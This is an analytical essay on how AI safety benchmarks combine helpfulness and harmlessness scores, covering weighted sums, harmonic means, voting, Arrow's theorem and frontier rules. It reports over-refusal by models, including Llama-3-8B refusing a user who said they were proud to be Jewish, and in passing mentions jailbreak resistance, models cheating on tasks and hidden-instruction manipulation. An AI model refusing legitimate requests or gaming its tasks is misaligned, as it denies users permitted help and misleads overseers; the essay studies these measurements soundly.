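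Reporting helpfulness alongside harmlessness also helps readers interpret a high safety score. GPT-6 Luna resisted 87.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 79.8% for GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a later card in which OpenAI reports adjusting two models' refusal boundaries after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. Readers couldn't tell from the safety figures alone how much such a change hinders legitimate users.

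### Single scores

FORTRESS, a test of national security and public safety risks, pairs each adversarial prompt with a benign one. Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard ranks models by risk and shows over-refusal in brackets. This effectively puts harmlessness first, so a model that refused everything would top the table, although readers would see its high over-refusal score in brackets.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines a version of FORTRESS with four other tests. The index averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. Artificial Analysis includes the compliance rate because otherwise a model that refused everything would score highest. It also restricts the index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. That makes a single score easier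 to defend, since people are less likely to disagree about how to weigh such harms.

There is a good case for publishing a single score. It is simple, and a buyer who can deploy only one model has to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness somehow. A published formula makes that weighting explicit, so others can criticise it. Without one, many readers will probably rank the models by whichever score they see first.

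Two scores can also be combined without a weighted sum. HiveTrace, which ranks systems for catching harmful content, uses the harmonic mean of the share of safe content passed and the share of harmful content caught. Like a product, this mean is low whenever either share is low. A system that blocks everything gets 0, whereas an arithmetic mean with a weight of 0.6 on catching harmful content would give it 60 out of 100.

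At equal weights, the harmonic mean still ranks Y first, with 76.8 to Z's 75.8 and X's 72. But a weighted harmonic mean ranks Z first when the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.54 and 0.67. So adding the scores rules Z out, but other ways of combining them into a single score need not.

### What an average hides

If helpfulness and safety are weighted equally, DeepSeek-R1-7B scores about 85 points on OR-Bench. A model that refused 30% of harmless requests and handled every harmful one safely would get the same score. Bao and colleagues object that a combined helpfulness–safety score doesn't show which of the two a model sacrificed.

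Publishing both scores doesn't fully solve the problem, because each is an average. In a test of hate speech about different groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Al Hasan and Biswas give an example in which the related Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who said only that they were proud to be Jewish.

Rare but severe failures are even easier to miss. Suppose 10 of 10,000 harmful test prompts ask for help with biological weapons. A model that helps with all ten loses only 0.1 points of harmlessness. At equal weights, answering another 0.1% of harmless requests would offset that loss.

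An average can also make a model look worse than it is, because a simple failure rate gives minor failures the same weight as help with a weapon. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from prompts about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to give an injection dose but then explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and counted many such responses as failures, even when they discouraged drug use.

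Some failures appear in neither score. In a pilot study, Bao and colleagues gave four models 91 invented prompts in which values conflicted, people could reasonably disagree, or important information was missing. They judged that only 13.7% of the responses handled the difficulty properly, for example by asking whether the user had authorisation. The study is too small to rank models, but it suggests that a cautious or fluent answer can score well without addressing the main problem.

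### Ranking by votes

Evaluators can avoid choosing scales and weights by ranking the models on each measure and counting each ranking as one vote. With only helpfulness and harmlessness, the vote between any two of X, Y and Z is a tie, because one model is more helpful and the other is more harmless. A third measure, such as speed, would then decide the whole ranking alone.

With more varied measures, a majority vote can produce a cycle with no overall winner. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared language models on accuracy, speed and brevity in a test of formal logic. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. The team searched over sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures and found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects.

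Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but makes the order of two models depend on which others are included. On a history test, adding Llama-2 moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus, although neither model's scores had changed. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals near the top of the ranking in 44 subjects.

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from 1950, shows that this problem is general. With at least three models and two measures, no method based only on rankings can meet all of these conditions:

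- It gives a consistent order for every possible combination of rankings.
- It puts one model above another whenever every measure does.
- It doesn't always follow a single measure.
- Its comparison of two models doesn't depend on how any other model ranks.

Contradictions needn't arise in practice, because real measures don't produce every possible combination of rankings. For instance, majority voting works if the models can be placed in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the models on each side lower the further they are from it. Gordienko and colleagues found that this held for every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked.

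A weighted sum with fixed scales also gives a consistent order, and adding a model never reverses the order of two others. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because the sum uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, which rankings discard. This requires assuming that those gaps are meaningful. If the scores are instead rescaled to the observed range, adding a model can reverse the order of two others.

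### Keeping more of the information

Publishing every score, or just the models on the frontier, avoids setting weights but leaves the choice to the reader. It also becomes less useful with more measures, because any model that alone leads on one measure is on the frontier. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker with 17 benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra was the least likely to cheat on its tasks, while Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest to manipulate with hidden instructions, so neither dominates the other.

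Other rules do produce a single winner, and the table shows the conditions under which each of the three models ranks first. The last rule uses hypervolume, which for a single model is the area of the rectangle with a reference point at one corner and the model's scores at the opposite corner.

| Rule | X leads | Z leads | Y leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Helpfulness weight above 0.56 | Never | Helpfulness weight below 0.56 |
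| Weighted harmonic mean | Helpfulness weight above 0.67 | Between 0.54 and 0.67 | Below 0.54 |
| Most helpful model that meets a harmlessness minimum | Minimum of 60 or less | Above 60, up to 72 | Above 72, up to 85 |
| Largest area | Reference point (65, 0) | Reference point (60, 50) | Reference point (0, 0) |

Hypervolume is the hardest of these rules to justify to a buyer, because its reference point has no obvious meaning unless it marks the lowest acceptable scores.

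Minimum scores can protect against rare, severe failures if each serious type of harm has its own minimum. But a small measurement error can decide whether a model passes, and a pass doesn't show how far the model was above the minimum. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz is uneasy about Google's statement that the model's red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds".

Reporting the range of weights for which each model leads shows whether the choice of weights matters. Among the five models on OR-Bench, Qwen leads for any weight on harmless requests between about 0.02 and 0.98. Buyers who disagree strongly about the weights can therefore still agree on Qwen, although they can't agree when choosing only between X and Y.

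Scoring the models across a range of weights would also show Z never ranking first, which could mislead a buyer who is unsure of the weights. Suppose the right weight on helpfulness could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. Within that range, X scores up to 7 points below the best model, Y up to 6.5, and Z up to 3.8. A buyer who averaged over the possible weights would still choose X or Y, because the average of several weighted sums is another weighted sum. But a buyer who wanted to limit the largest possible shortfall would choose Z, even if their true preferences were a weighted sum.
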